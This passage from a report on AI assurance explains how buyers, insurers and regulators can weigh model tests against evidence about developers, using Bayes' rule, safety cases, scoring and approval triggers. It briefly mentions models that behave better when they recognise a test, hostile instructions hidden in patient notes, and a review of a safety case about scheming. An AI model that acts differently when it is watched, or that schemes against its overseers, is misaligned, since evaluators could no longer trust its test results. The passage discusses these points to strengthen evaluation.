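The restrictions on DeepSeek's service gave an early warning about data, and CAISI's tests gave one about hijacking and misuse. Neither could have replaced the other. Running the model on servers outside China under another company's control would resolve most of the concern about data. Resolving the concern about hijacking and misuse would require a safer model or strong safeguards around it, followed by new tests. DeepSeek has released newer models since CAISI's evaluation, so a hospital that wants to run one should test that version with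 hostile instructions hidden in patient notes, whatever it decides about the app.

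## Combining both kinds of evidence into one decision

The hospital may get a good test result for a model whose developer it doubts, or a mediocre one for a model whose developer it admires. What it knows about the developer affects how much it can rely on a good test result, and it would ignore this if it scored the model and the developer separately and took the average.

### What a pass is worth

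Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Here it combines the probability, estimated before the test, that the model is unsafe with how often safe and unsafe models pass. If unsafe models pass almost as often as safe ones, a pass is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe before the test, *a* the chance that a safe model passes, and *b* the chance that an unsafe one does. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is:

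*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose the hospital calls a model unsafe if it leaves out allergies more often than the hospital's doctors do. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so *p* is 0.2. If 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones pass the test, 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes then has a 20 in 780 chance of being unsafe, or about 2.6%. The table varies these figures but keeps *a* at 0.95.

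| Situation | *p* | *b* | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average developer, strict test | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| Average developer, weak test | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13.6% |
| Developer with a good record, strict test | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Developer with a good record, weak test | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3.2% |

Evidence about the developer can change both *p* and *b*. A good record lowers *p* if careful companies release fewer unsafe models. The value of *b* depends partly on how the developer ran the test. If it tried nine independent versions and published only the best result, an unsafe model's chance of passing would rise from 10% to about 61%, since 1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61. The value of *b* is also higher if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

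With these numbers, a model that passes a weak test and comes from a developer with a good record is slightly more likely to be unsafe than one that passes a strict test and comes from an average developer. A good record also doesn't justify overlooking a failure. If the model fails the strict test, the chance that it is unsafe is about 82% for the average developer and still about 49% for the one with a good record.

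Real assessors rarely know these probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but also found that trying could improve the argument. The hospital can still test a range of values. With the strict test, increasing *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the answer from 1.2% to 6.6%. If the hospital would make the same decision at 1.2% and 6.6%, it doesn't need a better estimate of *p*.

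### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the developer reports in its system card that the model passed the strict test, then cites the same pass in its governance report as proof that its safety process works. A buyer who treated these as two independent passes would calculate a 0.3% chance that the model is unsafe. The correct figure is still 2.6%, because the governance report adds no new test.

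This mistake is harder to notice when the card is detailed and looks candid. The hospital lowers *p* because the card makes the company look careful, then updates again on the test results in the card. If the company left out its worst results, both steps are wrong for the same reason. The hospital should note who produced each piece of evidence and from what data. If several items would all be wrong together, it should count them as one. A test the hospital runs on its own notes is valuable partly because the developer did not produce it.

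An outside audit may not solve the problem. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, may partly repeat the company's own claims. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and could catch the company choosing only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, so a hospital would normally have to use an audit that someone else had commissioned.

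Interviews can supply evidence not written by the developer. Kim and colleagues designed their assurance method to include a system's users and the people it affects, as well as its developers and managers. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found problems specific to each system, but two trials are not enough to show that the method works generally.

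### Setting out the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and whoever writes a safety case should keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. In the usual process that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes, a developer prepares the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

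The case starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the hospital, the main claim might be that doctors can use the summaries without putting patients with allergies at unacceptable risk.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from the model or system | Evidence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely leaves out an allergy | Results on the hospital's own notes | Known types of failure, including unpublished ones |
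| Staff use the version that passed | Repeated tests through a staff account | Written confirmation of the version and a log of changes |
| Doctors catch most of the omissions that remain | A trial with deliberately faulty summaries | Advice on where omissions are most likely |
| The hospital will hear about new faults quickly | Reports from daily use | Dates on which the developer warned customers about past faults |

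This layout makes gaps in the argument easier to see. A hospital with excellent test results but no change log would have strong support for the claim about allergies and weak support for the claim about versions. The layout also makes double counting easier to spot, because the same document would appear in several places.

A safety case usually concerns one system, unlike a company-wide safety framework, but still needs evidence about the company. AISI expects safety cases to combine test results with evidence about how people will use the system and how the company is organised.

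Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticised the safety case for not specifying whether "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The review also found it unclear which employees would use the model and whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 staff. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reads the claim as covering any internal use at Google, so careful readers can evidently disagree about what was claimed.

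The claim did not cover customers, so a hospital could not have used it anyway. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that developers give customers component safety cases about the model, which customers can build into their own arguments. These would describe the known ways the model fails, how reliable it is and which configuration the evidence covers. A component safety case would help the hospital more than another general safety score, because the hospital could check whether its staff were likely to trigger the known failures.

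Developers do not yet use safety cases consistently. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched actual practice. A safety case can therefore rely on a control that nobody has tested.

### A safety case for a whole company

Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case", which would combine evidence about a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) had already suggested that developers include evidence about information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. One option was to require a high enough score on an independent assessment of safety culture.

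A company-wide case would have to cover systems that customers never see. At OpenAI, it would have had to include the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and explain why the company did not need to monitor models during hacking tests. Writing that explanation might have exposed the gap in monitoring, but only if the case had listed those tests.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a safety case for a developer's internal use of models. It would consider the risk from both models and employees, including whether either had a motive to cause damage. The developer would have to show only that using the model internally did not add meaningfully more risk than publicly available systems already pose. This standard is practical, but it would become easier to meet as public systems became more dangerous.

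A developer also has a reason to argue for the release it wants. The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that companies are unlikely to hold back from building extremely capable AI because they can't make a very strong case for its safety. It also says that the more responsible companies probably shouldn't hold back alone. If this is right, a safety case can inform a company's decision, but someone outside the company must be able to block it.

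### Why a single score can mislead

A buyer might prefer a single score. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) envisage one for an AI agent, based on its guardrails, monitoring and performance under stress, and on the governance of the organisation using it. They take the idea from American property insurance, where a scale from 0 to 105.5 rates how well a community can fight fires, and homes in communities with better ratings cost less to insure.

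The main objection to averaging is that strengths in some areas can hide a fatal weakness in another. A product that scored 95 in four equally weighted areas and zero in data security would average 76, the same as a product that scored 76 in all five. A hospital could reasonably buy the second product but should reject the first.

Real scoring systems have the same problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), safety culture counts for a tenth of the governance score, and Google's framework scored 12% for it. If that score fell to zero, the governance score would drop by only 1.2 points. Governance is one of four equally weighted areas, so the total would drop by 0.3 points.

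A combined score is still useful for setting prices or choosing between acceptable products. The assessor should first reject any product with a disqualifying fault, then score the rest.

### A hospital buying a product

England's National Health Service (NHS) already asks for evidence from both the supplier and the buyer. The closest example is its scheme for ambient scribing products, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* requires suppliers on its registry to complete an assessment of their technology and register the product as at least a Class 1 medical device. Staff must review and approve what the product writes before anyone acts on it, and the hospital should keep auditing the product's accuracy.

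Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes two clinical safety standards that divide the work between the supplier and the NHS organisation buying the product. DCB0129 requires the supplier to verify its product's safety, while DCB0160 requires the NHS organisation to write its own safety case, keep a log of hazards and set up monitoring. The NHS organisation also has to confirm that the supplier has done its part. This division is sensible because the supplier knows how it built the product and the NHS organisation knows how its staff will use it.

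A place on the registry is weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* leaves NHS organisations responsible for using the products safely. In its tender notice, NHS England asks suppliers for evidence of benefit in the relevant care setting but accepts case studies, and suppliers can choose which ones to submit.

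One US scheme assesses the hospital that uses the AI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification examines the hospital's governance and does not cover individual AI products. A certified hospital could still buy a poor summariser. But the Joint Commission's earlier guidance, as summarised in Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, tells hospitals to ask suppliers for validation evidence and, where possible, for help testing the product on a representative local sample.

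The hospital should therefore require the model to pass a test on at least 1,000 different notes from the hospital's own records, including scans, run through an ordinary staff account. It should ask the developer or supplier for the exact version, known failures, data protection terms, advance notice of changes and a promise to report serious faults. If another company sells the product, the hospital needs that company to get the same commitments from the model's developer.

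### An insurer pricing a policy

An insurer has to estimate how often an AI system will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost. Past claims are a poor guide when models change every few months, so Trout and colleagues suggest using tests as well. Tests under ordinary conditions help to estimate how often the system fails, while deliberate attacks on it show how bad a failure could be. Their simplified formula is:

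Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared-failure loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a hospital's AI writes 200,000 summaries a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer might take off 20% for good safeguards, then add 50% because the system works in medicine, then add 20% to the result because one faulty model could affect many customers at once. That gives $144,000, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium raises the premium to $160,000. All these figures are invented.

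The claim rate is the hardest number to find. Even if a thousand notes were checked and found clean, about 0.3% of summaries could still have omissions, or 600 a year, and the insurer would have to guess how many of those would lead to a claim.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask what the system may do without human approval, who manages its risks and what authority that person has. Insurers should also see test results, incident logs and evidence that the customer can return to an earlier version. Customers with better controls could get a discount. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%.

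Most of these questions concern the customer, but a fault at the model's developer could cause the largest losses. Three developers supply more than 80% of the market for business access to foundation models, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such losses for now. That protects the insurer but leaves the hospital without cover for one of the main risks it may have hoped to insure. Investigators would need detailed logs to tell whether the model or the hospital's configuration had caused an omission.

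A buyer should check the wording of any policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers' public materials emphasise different risks. Munich Re, for instance, focuses on models whose performance declines, and Armilla on invented answers. Because the study covers public materials, it can't show which claims insurers would pay.

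Insurance might also make customers more careful. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that if a law required developers to buy cover but let financially weak insurers sell it, insurers might compete by charging too little for the risk, although the author expects this effect to be modest.

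### A regulator deciding on a release

None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to get approval before every release, although the US Commerce Department did order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. Google's framework shows roughly how approval could work. Once a model has reached a danger threshold, Google can release it or use it internally on a large scale only after the company's governance body has judged the safety case adequate. A regulator could make the same judgement from outside the company that wants to release the model.

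The regulator should require outside tests of the final model with and without its safeguards, and a safety case for that exact configuration. It should also require the developer to provide a list of the models in internal use, evidence that monitoring covers them, a review of how well the company protects its weights, and records of serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The regulator could similarly treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse approval.

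The acceptable level of doubt depends on the possible harm. A 0.6% chance that a summariser is unsafe might be acceptable to a hospital whose doctors check every summary, but the same chance that a model would give effective help with a biological weapon would be far too high, however good the developer's record. The regulator also has to consider that refusing a safe model could delay benefits for millions of people, whereas a hospital that rejects a safe product can usually buy another.

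### Blocking and reopening a decision

Assessors should write down in advance which findings are disqualifying, just as they set a pass mark before a test. Any finding in the two middle columns should block approval, whatever the rest of the evidence shows.

| User | Finding about the model or system | Finding about the developer or organisation | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
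| Hospital | It leaves out allergies more often than the hospital's limit allows | The supplier won't identify the version, give notice of changes or provide the required safety documents | A new model, prompt, filter or type of note; a serious omission; the end date in the test report |
| Insurer | Attackers can make it cause a loss larger than the insurer can bear, and no control limits the damage | The customer gave false answers, keeps no usable logs or has nobody with authority to stop the system | A failed repeat test, a new power to act without approval, much heavier use, or a large claim |
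| Regulator | Outside testers can reliably get catastrophic help from it despite its safeguards | The developer hides a serious incident, refuses essential access or cannot protect dangerous weights | A large gain in ability, a serious internal incident, stolen weights or a weaker safety framework |

A block can be temporary. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between, after which the insurer could raise the premium or decline to renew the policy. Allowing time for repairs works for an incomplete incident plan, but a hospital shouldn't keep using a product that omits allergies while the supplier fixes it. The NHS has apparently taken a similar view of products that lack the required approvals. According to iatroX's *NHS AI scribes in 2025*, a June 2025 notice told organisations to pause any use of scribing products that did not comply.

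A buyer can reopen a decision without repeating the whole assessment. A new system prompt might require rerunning the allergy test, while a concealed incident would require re-examining everything the developer had supplied. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in ability should trigger a new assessment. Until there is agreement, the buyer and supplier can list in their contract the specific changes that would trigger one.

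Somebody also has to act on the trigger, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack show. The hospital should name the person who receives reports of missed allergies, give that person the authority to suspend the product, and make sure doctors can work without it.
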